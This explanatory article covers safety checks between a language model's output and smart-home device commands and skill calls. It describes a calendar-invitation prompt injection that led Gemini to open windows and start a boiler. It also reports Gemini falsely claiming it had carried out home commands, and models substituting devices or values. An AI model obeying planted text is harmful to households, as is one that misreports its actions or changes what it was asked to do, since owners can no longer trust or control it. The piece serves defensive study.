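# Safety checks between a language model's output and actions by devices and third-party skills

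## How a model's output becomes a device command or a skill call

A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa or Google Assistant, is a program that responds to a spoken or typed request by answering a question, operating a device in the home or passing the job to an outside company. Amazon and Google have both rebuilt their assistants around large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text in reply to the text they receive. Because a language model cannot switch on a lamp itself, engineers surround it with ordinary software that reads its output, looks for a line in an agreed format and runs the operation named in that line.

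Such a line is a *tool call*, structured output that names an operation and its arguments, for example `turn_on_device(device="living room light")`. The *orchestrator* is the software that builds the model's prompt (the text the model receives), reads the output and passes tool calls on. The *device controller* turns a tool call into a command that a physical device can carry out. Before the call is executed, a developer can check whether it is well formed, whether the person giving the order is allowed to, whose words led to the call, whether it breaks a rule, and whether the user really wants it. If the developer adds no checks, the system acts on whatever the model writes.

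### One request, step by step

Amazon's US patent application 2025/0006196, *Natural Language Generation* (2025), filed in June 2023, gives a fairly complete description of such a system. It follows the request "turn on the living room light" through to the lamp. Amazon may have used all, part or none of this design in its products, but its accounts of its current assistant describe the same main parts.

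A speech recogniser first turns the audio into several candidate transcripts, each with a confidence score, and passes the best one to the orchestrator. Before sending the transcript to the model, the orchestrator lists the information to fetch for it: operations that might serve the request, examples of their use, the current states of related devices, and context such as the time, the weather or the user's earlier requests.

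The software searches for operations by similarity of meaning. Each operation has a short description in plain language, such as "used to power on a device" for `turn_on_device`. The software encodes the description and the user's sentence as lists of numbers, *d* and *u*, and can compare them by the cosine of the angle between them, (*u* · *d*) / (|*u*| |*d*|), which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. It puts the highest-scoring operations into the prompt. It compares examples with the user's sentence in the same way. For devices, it also considers location, so a request picked up by a kitchen speaker can add the oven and the fridge to the prompt.

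Another Amazon patent, *Component shortlisting*, explains why only some operations are included in the prompt. A prompt that listed every available operation would grow in proportion to their number, and the computation needed to run the model would grow at least as fast, in many cases with the square of the prompt's length. The patent therefore combines several ways of picking candidates: matching the request against sample requests, having a language model write a search query to run against the operations' descriptions, and applying fixed rules. The shortlist is tuned to avoid missing useful operations, and later steps make the finer choice. Apart from filters on things like device type and location, operations are chosen for their relevance to the request, with no check at this stage on whether the person speaking should have access to them.

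The finished prompt for the lamp contains one available operation, an explanation of the output format, one worked example (a request to turn on all indoor lights, answered with two calls), a list of the user's four lights and the user's sentence. The output format has labelled lines for a thought, an action, an observation and a response. The model first writes a thought saying that the user is trying to turn on the living room light, then an action line with the tool call.

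A parser removes the label "Action:" and keeps the call. An execution component fills in any missing arguments and sends the call to the part of the system that handles that operation. Here that is the device controller, which finds the lamp that "living room light" refers to and tells it to turn on. If the user had wanted a pizza or a taxi, the call would have gone to a *skill component*, which deals with outside companies' services.

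The orchestrator then receives the result, which may be "success", "failed", "more information needed" or the cause of an error. It adds the result to the prompt as an observation, below the steps so far, and runs the model again. This time the model responds that the living room light is now on, and a speech synthesiser reads the response out. If the model had written another action instead, the loop would have repeated. The loop ends when the output contains no action, when the user has had a response, or when the model writes a special "exit" action.

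The model words the arguments of a tool call itself, which matters for safety. When a user in another of the patent's examples asks how many people live in the capital of France, the model can write a tool call about Paris. That is helpful, but it means the device controller receives the model's version of a request, which can be wrong.

The result of every command or call also becomes input to the model. A lamp returns the word "success", which is harmless, but a web search or an email service returns text that somebody else wrote. In *indirect prompt injection*, such content contains hidden instructions, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The prompt labels the user's words and the results differently, but the labels are just more text in the same string, and nothing forces the model to treat the two differently.

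In one of the patent's examples, a user asks for the outdoor lights to be on whenever someone opens the garage. The resulting call creates a routine, a standing rule that keeps operating devices after the conversation ends. A check that covered only direct device commands would miss this call.

### What stands between the parser and the lamp

In Amazon's design, no step between parsing and execution evaluates the proposed action, though a few passages in *Natural Language Generation* describe something close. In some versions, the orchestrator screens the model's output for bias, harmful or violent content, profanity and hallucination (confident statements with no basis), checking facts against a knowledge base if necessary. This screen is for content a person might read or hear, and a call to unlock a door would pass it. *Natural Language Generation* also states in general terms that such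 a system will ordinarily respect user permissions and act only with the user's approval, but it describes no mechanism for this. The firmest rule, which covers outside services, is that the system may not invoke a skill the user has not enabled. However, the user enables a skill only once, and that covers whatever the skill is later asked to do.

The claims, the numbered sentences that define what a patent would protect, follow the same sequence. In claim 1, the system finds a device that belongs to the user's profile and can perform the action, but it does this before building the prompt, as input for the model. The next step after the model's output is "causing the first device to perform the first action". The European counterpart, *Causing Performance of an Action Based on Natural Language User Input* (Wang, Metallinou and colleagues, 2026), written for Amazon, also goes directly from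 the model's output to performing the action.

This is weak evidence about what Amazon runs, because patent lawyers leave out what is not new, and a claim with fewer steps covers more systems. But the design does show that the loop works without a check on actions, so a developer has to decide to add one.

### Fixed intents and generated calls

Before language models, assistants worked from lists of phrases. *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer Werner Vogels, describes how developers had to anticipate the exact phrases people would use, while users had to remember formulas that began with "Alexa, ask" and the skill's name. Software matched each phrase to an *intent*, a named operation with slots for details such as the device. Home Assistant, an open-source program that people run on a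 computer at home, still comes with such a list. Home Assistant's *Talking to Assist* lists commands such as "turn on the living room light", "lock all the doors" and "open the main door", and tells users to give device names exactly as they have defined them or to create an alias.

An intent matcher maps each sentence to one of a finite set of commands or to "no match". A fixed list of commands is not necessarily safe, because the matcher makes mistakes and the list includes "open the main door". But a developer can list and test everything the system can do, and an unfamiliar phrase usually triggers no action.

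Generated calls are less constrained. The software can still run only a finite set of operations that someone has defined, but the arguments may be free text and calls can follow one another. With 20 operations, chains of four calls allow 20⁴, or 160,000, possible sequences, even without counting different arguments. More important, no one has written down which request leads to which sequence, which depends on the model's training and the wording of the prompt.

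With a language model, users can control devices without naming an operation. *New developer tools to build LLM-powered experiences with Alexa* (Yoshitake, 2023) previews an assistant that starts the robot vacuum when a user says "Alexa, the floor is dirty" and produces a set of colours and an energy level when asked to make the lights "like a misty forest". Previously, the user would have had to choose the lighting from a predefined list of scenes.

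In the post that introduced Alexa+, its assistant built on language models, Amazon acknowledged that models can be unpredictable and often answer the same question differently, which may be acceptable in chat "but not when you're controlling devices in your home". Amazon's remedy was grounding, which ties the model's answers to reliable information. Grounding helps with questions about the news and may help the model pick a device that exists, but it doesn't determine whether an action, such as opening the front door, should be carried out.

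Yoshitake's sample code also contains an early case of a safeguard that is only words. The function that books a restaurant table carries a description for the model to read, which includes the instruction to "confirm with the user before reserving". If the model follows it, the user gets a question. If the model skips it, nothing else in the sample stops the booking. A line of code between parser and execution would hold no matter what the model wrote. The sample command to the vacuum is bare in another way: it carries an action, a target room and a state, and no field for who asked or why. (Samples leave things out, so the real message may hold more.)

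The old method is still in use. Amazon's patent application includes a router that can send a request to an older orchestrator, to the one with the language model, or to both when the choice is uncertain. A home may well use both fixed intents and generated calls, so a check that covers only one path would miss commands sent through the other.

### Alexa+, Gemini for Home and Home Assistant in 2026

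The word "skill" now has two meanings, with different risks. A *voice skill* is a third-party service that a voice assistant calls over the network, and its code runs on the third party's servers. A bad voice skill can misuse the requests it receives or return misleading text. An *agent skill* is a package of written instructions, often with code, that an AI agent (a model set up to carry out tasks through tool calls) loads and follows, so a bad one can direct the agent's own actions.

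Both kinds of skill appear in Amazon's developer documentation of August 2026. Alexa+ connects to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a service list the operations it offers and an assistant call them. The outside company runs a server that defines its tools, and registers an *add-on* that connects Alexa+ to the server. The add-on counts as a voice skill in the sense used here. A registry records what the add-on can do. The model's reasoning determines when and how to use it, and the orchestrator coordinates the process. The request goes through the add-on to the company's server, and the response returns the same way. Developers can set up the add-on with an agent skill that Amazon supplies.

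This is essentially the patent's loop, with a registry in place of the list of operations. In the older Alexa, users had to name a skill to reach it. They can still browse a store and enable add-ons there, but Amazon also offers partners Natural Discovery, which brings up their content based on the customer's context and intent, with "No name recognition required." The system can therefore pick the service, and the user may not have had any particular company in mind.

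On 23 July 2026, Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) announced a toolkit for device makers whose products have functions that Alexa could not previously operate. In the company's example, a user mentions a child's football shirt that needs a deep clean but has a cold-wash label, and Alexa+ chooses among a washing machine's 30 cycles. The first brands include Yale Home, which makes locks, and Moen Flo, which makes devices that monitor and shut off a home's water. The announcement also opened Alexa+ to companies' existing MCP servers, with Priceline, Lyft and Virgin Atlantic among the first to build on them. It added Amazon Wallet, which lets a customer pay an outside company with the card already saved in their Amazon account, so a tool call can spend money. The new routes are in preview, and several of the partners had only announced plans for later in the year.

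Google has moved in the same direction with Gemini for Home, which replaces Google Assistant on its speakers and displays. According to heise online's *Major remodelling of Google Home*, Google says that it redesigned its smart-home architecture from the ground up and that users no longer need rigid commands. Google's *Empowering service providers and hardware partners with Gemini for Home*, from May 2026, describes combining Gemini features with the Google Home APIs, the interfaces through which software reaches hundreds of millions of devices. Its stated aim is a home that "acts proactively on your behalf". When a home acts without a new request, the most obvious evidence that someone wanted the action is missing.

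According to Google's help page, *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, once someone switches a home to the new assistant, everyone in the home can use it immediately, and the home cannot go back to the old one. Diaz (2026), in *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini*, reported at the end of October that the assistant had been having problems and that Google was releasing a large fix.

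Home Assistant leaves more to the owner, who must *expose* a device to its voice assistant, Assist, before users can control it by voice. Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home* (2024) shows a second setting for language models, an options screen where the owner picks the interface that an AI agent may use to reach the home. Developers can also write their own interfaces with other powers. If the interface respects the owner's list of exposed devices, the model cannot operate an unexposed lock, however it phrases its call. This barrier is real but coarse, because it determines only which devices the assistant can operate, regardless of who is speaking, the time of day, or who suggested the action.

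### Why screening text does not screen actions

Companies that offer chatbots already filter what their models write. This works, to the extent that it does, because the harm is mostly in the words, and the filter checks the same words the user reads. The same filter may not be enough to protect a home, where the model's output becomes device commands.

Whether a tool call is harmful depends on the home in which it runs. Suppose one household has a lamp named "living room light". In another, the lamp with that name broke, and someone plugged a fan heater into the same smart socket without changing the name. The call `turn_on_device(device="living room light")` is identical in both homes, but in the second it may start a heater next to a curtain while everyone is out. A filter that reads only the call cannot distinguish the two cases. Similarly, opening a window is pleasant on a warm afternoon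 when the owner is in the room, but it exposes an empty ground-floor flat to burglars. A crude filter might also make the opposite error and block a harmless request such as "kill the lights".

Where a call comes from matters as much as the circumstances in which it is made. The same call can come from the owner's request or, as researchers demonstrated with Google's Gemini, from a sentence that a stranger planted in a calendar invitation.

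A person who reads a bad answer can disbelieve it before doing anything. In the loop above, the device acts before the assistant reports, so the user's first chance to object comes after the door is unlocked. This delay hardly matters for actions that are easy to reverse, such as switching on a lamp, but it might matter a great deal for a payment or an open door.

### The action gate

An *action gate* is any check between the model's output and execution that answers allow, ask or deny. In its full form it is a function of six inputs:

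*g*(requester, operation, device, arguments, provenance, state) ∈ {allow, ask, deny}

"Ask" means that the system asks a person to confirm the action before continuing. *Provenance* is a record of whether each part of a command came from the user's voice, an email, a web page or a skill's reply. *State* is the condition of the device and its surroundings, such as whether the oven is already on or anyone is at home. Amazon's patent design already includes most of this information but uses it for other purposes.

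| Input | Value for the lamp request | Where it sits in *Natural Language Generation* |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | An adult of the household | Likelihood scores from a voice-recognition component |
| Operation | `turn_on_device` | The parser's output |
| Device | One particular lamp | The device controller, which resolves the name |
| Arguments | None besides the device | The parser's output, sometimes completed later |
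| Provenance | The user's own spoken sentence | Labels in the prompt; the tool call carries none |
| State | Lamp off, someone at home | Device states and context, fetched for the prompt |

The requester column covers both *authentication*, which establishes who is making a request, and *authorisation*, which decides whether that person or program may have the action done. A system can recognise the voice of the family's ten-year-old but have no rule about whether the child may unlock the door, or it can have a good rule but mistake the child for a parent.

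Few real gates use all six inputs. Suppose two requests differ in only one input, and the first should be allowed and the second denied. A gate that ignores that input makes the same decision for both, so it gets at least one wrong. More training or a better-written rule will not help, because the gate never receives the fact that distinguishes the two requests. The fan heater example is such a pair for state, and the calendar invitation example is one for provenance. A text filter, which receives little beyond the operation and the arguments, fails on both pairs.

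The gate also has to check the call in the form the device will receive. In Amazon's design, the execution component may fill in arguments after parsing, and the device controller later matches a name to a physical device. A gate placed right after the parser could therefore approve an incomplete call, or approve the name "living room light" when the device being powered is a heater.

Developers can also put several partial gates in a row, such as one for permissions and one for the state of the home. If they rank the answers allow < ask < deny and always take the strictest, an extra gate can never turn a refusal into permission. However, each gate will sometimes refuse a legitimate request. If five gates each stop 2 per cent of legitimate requests independently, together they stop 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10 per cent. Few households would accept that rate for a lamp, though many might for the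 front door.

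## What a wrong command can do and how its risk is scored

The number of wrongly refused requests a household should put up with depends on what the wrongly allowed ones would do. Here, a wrong command is one that the user did not want or that puts someone or something in the home at risk. It has four possible causes: the model misunderstands the user, the user asks for something unsafe, outside text steers the model, or a skill is faulty or hostile.

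### Four causes of a wrong command

Wrong commands commonly arise from misunderstanding. For example, someone in the kitchen might tell a friend that they should turn the oven on, and a smart speaker might take this as an order and heat the oven with a plastic chopping board inside. In October 2026, Google released a fix for a related but harmless fault, in which Gemini responded that it had misunderstood commands nobody had given (Schenck, 2026, *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs*). *PromptShield Home* (2026), a pilot test for smart-home assistants, consists of 19 scenarios that researchers recorded in a real residence. In seven of them, people speak without addressing the assistant, and the correct decision is to block the action.

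Sometimes the model understands a request correctly, but the request itself is dangerous. For example, a parent might ask for the nursery window to be opened wide on a hot night, forgetting that the toddler can now climb onto the sill. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests AI agents on such requests in 91 hazardous scenes in a simulated home. Each scene has a plain instruction and three rewordings that hide the harmful request or give it an everyday reason. Another 12 scenes involve requests for the same kinds of action with nothing at risk, which would reveal an agent that refuses everything.

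Text from outside sources can steer the model. For example, a stranger can send the owner a calendar invitation that contains a hidden instruction to open a window. When the owner asks the assistant what is on this week, it lists the appointments and also opens the window.

A third-party recipe skill written for American kitchens might return an oven temperature of 225 degrees for a slow roast, meaning Fahrenheit (about 107 °C). An oven that works in Celsius would heat to 225 °C. A hostile skill could send the same number on purpose.

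All four cases can look alike by the time the call reaches the device controller, but the cause still matters because each check helps with only some of them. A confirmation question such as "Shall I turn on the oven?" would probably catch the misheard remark, but the parent in the nursery example would answer yes. A record of where each instruction came from would expose the stranger's instruction, but it wouldn't help with the nursery example because that instruction did come from the parent.

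### The calendar invitation study

The best-known demonstration of outside text controlling devices in a home dates from August 2025. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair) describes attacks on Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. The attacker needs a laptop and the victim's email address, but no access to the model's inner workings. The attacker sends an invitation or an email, or shares a document, with instructions in its title. When the victim later asks about upcoming events or new mail, the assistant reads the title with the other content, and the indirect prompt injection takes effect.

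Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) reports that the attack turned off the lights, turned on the boiler and rolled up the shutters over four windows in a Tel Aviv flat. The paper describes the last of these as opening the windows. The user had asked only about appointments, and no check compared the device commands with that request.

The home attacks are three of 14 scenarios, which the researchers sorted into five classes.

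| Class | How the planted text takes effect | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | It changes the assistant's replies in one conversation | Abusive speech, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | It enters the information the assistant keeps between conversations | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | It misuses the service through which it arrived | Deleting or adding calendar events |
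| Automatic agent invocation | It arrives through one service and sets off another | Opening windows, starting the boiler, switching lights |
| Automatic app invocation | It makes the assistant launch other apps on the phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video of the user, stealing meeting details, stealing emails, a self-spreading worm |

The evidence for the scenarios is uneven. For disinformation, the paper relies on an earlier researcher's blog post. It presents phishing and the worm as attacks that someone could carry out with techniques shown elsewhere in the study. The home attacks ran on real accounts and devices.

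The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to prepare defences. By the time of publication, it had expanded its use of confirmation prompts, tightened its handling of suspicious links and added classifiers to detect planted instructions. It had also rerun the original attacks, with variations, in internal tests. In its reply, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on a product in public use.

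Google raised a better objection through Andy Wen, a security director there, who told Wired that the researchers had changed the default settings on who can add events to a user's calendar. The researchers answered that some of the 14 attacks also worked through email subjects or document titles. That doesn't fully address the objection for home devices, because the paper describes all three device attacks as arriving by calendar invitation. Still, a stricter setting would not block invitations from a former partner or a colleague whom the calendar already recognises as a known sender.

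### How the study scores a window, a boiler and a light

Nassi and colleagues adapted their scoring from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rate the impact of an attack on four factors, each from negligible through minor, moderate and severe to critical, and keep only the worst:

*impact* = max(financial, operational, safety, privacy)

On the financial factor, a loss under $100 is minor and one above $10,000 is critical. The operational factor depends on how hard the action is to undo. Safety covers the user's mental health and physical surroundings, and privacy covers what an outsider learns or sees.

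Likelihood is the mean of six factors scored from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. Most of the 14 attacks get the same six scores:

- equipment, 3 (a laptop or smartphone is enough)
- expertise, 2 (roughly a computing graduate)
- window of opportunity, 3 (the attack works at any time)
- knowledge, 2 (the attacker must know the victim's email address)
- preparation time, 3 (less than a day)
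- user interaction, 2 (the victim does something routine, such as asking about meetings)

The mean is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, and a mean of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". Phishing is the exception because it works only if the victim then enters personal details. This lowers its interaction score to 0 and its mean to about 2.17, which counts as "likely". A matrix then combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating.

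| Likelihood | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (2.4 to 3.0) | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely (1.8 to under 2.4) | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely (1.2 to under 1.8) | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (0.6 to under 1.2) | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
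| Very unlikely (under 0.6) | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

The window, the boiler and the lights all fall in the top row of the matrix, so their risk ratings depend only on impact, which is set by the worst factor. For the boiler and the lights, that factor is safety, rated moderate, which makes their risk "high". An open window rates severe on safety, because a burglar could climb in, and critical on privacy, because someone could photograph the people inside. Its risk is therefore "critical", two steps above the boiler's.

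The window is therefore rated critical because of the risk of being photographed, not the risk of burglary. Without the privacy rating, it would be rated severe and its risk "very high", still one step above the boiler. If the part that moved in Tel Aviv was a shutter over a closed window, the privacy rating is also easier to defend than the burglary rating.

The scenarios involving the windows, the video stream, the stolen emails and the worm are rated critical. Phishing and stolen meeting details are rated very high, and abusive speech, the boiler, the lights and locating the user are rated high. Ten of the 14 scenarios, or 71 per cent, are therefore rated high or above. The paper's headline figure is 73 per cent, which matches 11 of 15 and probably comes from counting two routes to the video stream separately.

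The researchers then scored the same attacks against an assistant with added defences, including isolating its parts from each other and asking the user to confirm operations that involve outside data. They judged that an attacker would need a cluster of specialised processors (equipment 1), doctoral-level skill (expertise 1), inside knowledge of the defences (0) and months of preparation (0). With the other two scores unchanged, the mean falls to 7/6, or about 1.17, which is rated "unlikely". The risk drops from critical to medium for the window and from high to low for the boiler and the lights, leaving no scenario above medium.

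### How far to trust the scores

The scores after mitigation are estimates. The researchers proposed the combination of defences but did not attack an assistant that had it. The estimates are also sensitive to small changes, since a mean of 1.17 is just under the boundary at 1.2. If preparation took weeks instead of months, that factor would rise from 0 to 1, the mean would rise to 1.33, and the window's risk would return to high. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

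Another weakness of taking the mean is that high scores can offset a low one, even when the low score describes an obstacle that few attackers could get past. For example, an attack that anyone with the assistant's confidential source code could carry out in an afternoon would score 0 for knowledge and 3 for everything else. Its mean would be 2.5, the same as the calendar invitation's. Multiplying the factors, or taking the lowest, would give the attack a score of 0, which better reflects how hard it is to get the source code.

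"Very likely" here also means easy to carry out, not likely to be attempted often. The formula doesn't account for how many burglars want to enter this flat, know that its windows are connected and can find a way to the owner's calendar.

The impact scores are also judgements, and they are partly circular. The researchers defined the safety scale using their own attacks as examples. A boiler coming on illustrates "moderate" and a window opening illustrates "severe", so the window scores higher than the boiler on safety by definition. There is also at least one mistake in the ratings, because the paper describes the safety impact of disinformation as minor, which with a likelihood of "very likely" should give medium, but the final rating is low.

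The finding that the attacks worked still holds. But the researchers tested them on their own accounts and in their own surroundings, which was the ethical choice, so the tests can't show how much harm the same command would do in someone else's home.

As with the lamp and the fan heater, the same call can be more dangerous in one home than in another, so its score should depend on the home. On the study's scale, switching off a bedroom socket that powers a lamp would have a moderate impact and a high risk. If the socket powers a machine that helps someone breathe at night, both ratings become critical. An open window in an empty flat exposes nobody to a photographer, so its impact would drop from critical to severe. With an infant in the room, the worst outcome may be a fall, which would be critical for safety regardless of privacy.

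Newer tests for household agents deal with part of this. *CAPSafe* (2026) links each cause of a hazard to a particular action, the object properties that make the action dangerous, and a severity level. Its list of hazards came from earlier work, brainstorming and help from a language model. *Look Before You Jump In* takes its hazards from better-established sources: the UK's rating system for housing, which describes 21 hazard profiles and their causes, and an international guide to child safety in product standards. It adds property damage from surveys of home-insurance claims. *PromptShield Home* includes pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact, such as whether a room is empty or occupied. A developer could borrow all three ideas, but would still need to know who lives in the home and what is plugged in.

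### Reversibility

A second measure is how fully and how quickly someone can undo the action. The Gemini study includes this in its operational factor. All three device attacks rate as minor on that factor because the user can easily turn the lights off or close the window again. But the worst factor sets the impact, so being easy to undo never lowers an attack's score.

It helps to separate undoing the command from undoing its consequences. A rough formula for the harm is

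*H* = *H*₀ + *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂)

where *H*₀ is harm that nobody can take back, *r* is the further harm per hour while the wrong state lasts, *t*₁ is the time until someone notices and *t*₂ is the time needed to put things right. (The formula assumes that harm builds up at a steady rate, which is false for a fire.)

For the boiler, *H*₀ is close to zero. A 3-kilowatt heating element running continuously, at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, costs 90 cents an hour, or about $43 over a weekend away. That agrees with the study's rating of "minor" for financial loss, and a thermostat would usually keep the bill lower. For stolen emails, almost all the harm is in *H*₀, because the attacker keeps the copy. A door lock is harder to score, because the owner can lock the door again in a second, but a burglar who was waiting outside may already be in.

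In ordinary homes, *t*₁ may matter most. In 2019, before assistants used language models, several owners of the June oven, a connected countertop oven, found that theirs had turned on by itself. Mic's *Some ovens randomly heated up in the night* reports that one oven broiled at 400 °F (about 204 °C) for at least four hours while its owner slept, and another burned the potatoes left inside. A third owner woke to a phone notification that the oven was hot. Turning an oven off takes a moment, so almost all the danger came from the hours when nobody knew it was on.

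The Spoon's *June to release software update to prevent accidental oven preheating* described two changes that June planned. Owners would be able to disable remote preheating, though it would stay on by default. Later, the oven would turn off the heat after a set time if its sensors found no food inside. This cut-off limits the harm regardless of who or what gave the command, which none of the defences against planted text can do. It would not have saved the potatoes, though, because it works only when the oven is empty.

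Undoing a command also depends on accurate reports. In September 2026, Gemini on some smartwatches told users that it had carried out commands for lights, air conditioners and other home devices when nothing had happened (McNeal, 2026, *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home*). A false report that a heater is off is worse for the owner than an error message, because they may leave the house with the heater on. After Google said it had fixed the fault, some drivers found that Gemini refused home commands in their cars (Horne, 2026, *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*).

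Nassi and colleagues recommend that assistants tell users what they have done and offer a button to reverse it. They don't count either measure when they lower their risk scores, because they reason that neither prevents an attack. This makes sense for stolen emails, but when an attack turns on a boiler, a quick notice and a working off button remove most of the harm.

### Harm outside tests

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a language model's command to a home device injuring anyone, letting in a burglar or starting a fire outside a test. Wen told Wired in 2025 that no malicious hacker had used the Gemini flaws and that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". Google has an interest in saying so, but outside evidence supports the claim. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 studies and incidents involving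 attacks through prompts, and the only one it lists as manipulating home devices is the Gemini study.

Counts of AI incidents can include staged demonstrations, so they need careful reading. In the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, the entry *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* classes the staged home takeover as an "AI Incident", although it affected only the people who arranged it. The entry's AI-generated explanation is that the harm was "realized or at least demonstrated".

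Google searched an archive of billions of public web pages for known types of planted instructions and found mostly pranks and experiments by individual site owners, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Malicious instructions increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google explained that planted instructions are hard to count because many of its first hits were research papers and articles about prompt injection. A crawl of public pages also doesn't cover private calendars and inboxes, where the attack on the home came from.

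In everyday use, the usual problem is unreliability. In November, Keverenge (2026) wrote in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* that turning off the bedroom lights and setting a timer had become recurring problems for Google's users. June's ovens remain the closest thing to a dangerous real case. No owner reported a fire, according to a copy of The Verge's report on CodeProject, and the cause was unclear. Digital Trends' *Your smart oven might be more ready for breakfast than you realize* reported that June blamed the link to Alexa in one instance and suggested in another that the owner had tapped something in the app.

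That uncertainty is one reason the empty record offers little reassurance. A householder who finds a window open may blame a relative or the wind, and has little chance of discovering the mistake without a log of where the command came from. Makers of locks and water shut-off valves are also only now connecting their products to the new assistants, and researchers have good reason to keep dangerous equipment out of their experiments. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) gave its agents privileged user access in a test home with dummy devices and some real ones, such as a smart light, but left out every critical device to limit the risk.

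## Checking a command against the state of the home

Ordinary code can detect some wrong commands without guessing what the user meant. A command may refer to a room the home doesn't have, a function the device lacks, or a value outside the range the device accepts. To detect these errors, the software needs the current state of each device and a *registry*, which lists the home's rooms and devices, what each device can do, and which values it accepts.

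### Six checks on one request

Suppose a parent says "set the nursery heater to 35 degrees" in a home whose nursery has no heater, and the model writes `set_temperature(device="nursery heater", celsius=35)`. Software can test this call in six steps. The last step checks *preconditions*, which are facts about the device or the home that must be true before a command may run.

| Check | What the software looks up | Result for the nursery heater |
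|---|---|---|
| Format | The definition of `set_temperature` | Pass: one device and one number |
| Room | The list of rooms | Pass: the home has a nursery |
| Device | The devices in that room | Fail: the nursery has no heater |
| Capability | The device's operations | Would fail for a heater on a smart socket, which only turns on and off |
| Range | The limits for each value | Would fail for a heater with a maximum of 30 °C |
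| Preconditions | The current state of the home | Would fail if the heater may run only with the window closed and the window is open |

The software stops at the device check, and the assistant can give the parent a specific reason. The order matters because each step needs the answers from the steps before it. For example, the software can't look up the temperature range of a heater that doesn't exist. The simulator in *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test from the appliance maker Midea, similarly rejects a call with the wrong operation, type, range or option and leaves the home unchanged.

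When a value is out of range, the software should refuse it rather than substitute the nearest permitted one. If a request for a higher temperature were reduced to a heater's limit of 30 °C, the heater would still make a nursery dangerously hot, at a setting nobody requested. Language models can also make this substitution themselves, before the software checks the value. In *Trail*, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) described a small home to three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model from Alibaba, and asked for the balcony light to be set to 150 per cent. The models output 150, 120 and 100. A range check would reject 150 and 120 but accept 100, although the request was for 150.

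Models also substitute devices. When the researchers asked for a bedroom air conditioner that the home didn't have, the largest model invented one, and the two smaller models set the living room thermostat instead. Checking that the device exists catches the invented air conditioner but not the substitution, because the living room does have a thermostat. In the nursery example, the same mistake could make the living room hot.

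Masood and colleagues avoid some of this by having the model choose from lists instead of writing free text. Their system, Trail, gives the model a list of the home's rooms, then the devices in the chosen room, then that device's operations. Each list also includes "none", and the model assigns a probability to every option. The model therefore cannot invent a device, and if the requested device is missing, "none" should get a high probability.

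Preconditions are harder to check than the other five because they change by the minute. In *OmniSmartHome*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) build infeasible requests from three causes: something is missing, the device has reached a physical limit, or the timing contradicts another constraint. For example, a request made at five for the dishwasher to finish by six is infeasible because of its timing if the cycle takes two hours. To catch such requests, the software needs recent readings as well as the registry. Even then, a door that was closed during the check may be open when the command arrives, so the safest place for the check is in the device, at the moment it acts. If a sensor has stopped reporting, a lamp can reasonably carry out a command anyway, but a heater should not.

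It would be convenient if the model noticed dangerous states without a written list of preconditions. *SmartBench* (2026) tested 13 models on 4,400 normal and abnormal snapshots and sequences of device states. Most did poorly, and even when a model detected a problem, it often failed to explain the cause. Developers would do better to write the preconditions they know of as code. (Conflicts between automation rules need a wider check, since each rule may be fine alone.)

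All six checks depend on the registry being accurate. In the home where someone plugged a fan heater into the lamp's socket, the registry still lists a light, so a command to turn on the light passes every check.

### HomeBench: asking for devices that are not there

In *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognise requests that a home cannot carry out. They built 100 simulated homes with 12 kinds of room and at least 47 devices each, and more than 170,000 instructions. For a valid instruction, they took a machine command that the home supports and had GPT-3.5 turn it into a sentence a user might say. For an invalid one, they picked a device or function that the home lacks and had GPT-3.5 write a request for it. Instructions for several devices combine up to ten operations drawn at random from the valid pool, the invalid pool or both. The researchers then rated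 a tenth of the instructions in each home for fluency and accuracy and kept the home if the ratings were high enough.

The correct answer to an impossible operation is an error code. A model succeeds on an instruction only if it gets every operation in the instruction right. The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the 13 models.

| Model | One device, valid | One device, invalid | Several, all valid | Several, all invalid | Several, mixed |
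|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Number of test instructions* | *6,187* | *6,765* | *245* | *97* | *4,072* |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 46.7 | 79.1 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o, four examples | 74.3 | 87.1 | 45.7 | 61.9 | 23.4 |
| o3-mini, four examples | 83.8 | 88.4 | 57.5 | 64.0 | 38.5 |
| Gemma2-27B, four examples | 79.4 | 11.1 | 48.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four examples | 67.0 | 14.1 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

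Gemma2-27B, an open model from Google, is the most worrying case. It handled ordinary commands almost as well as o3-mini but failed on eight of every nine requests for something that didn't exist. A developer who tested only valid commands would have thought the two models were similar.

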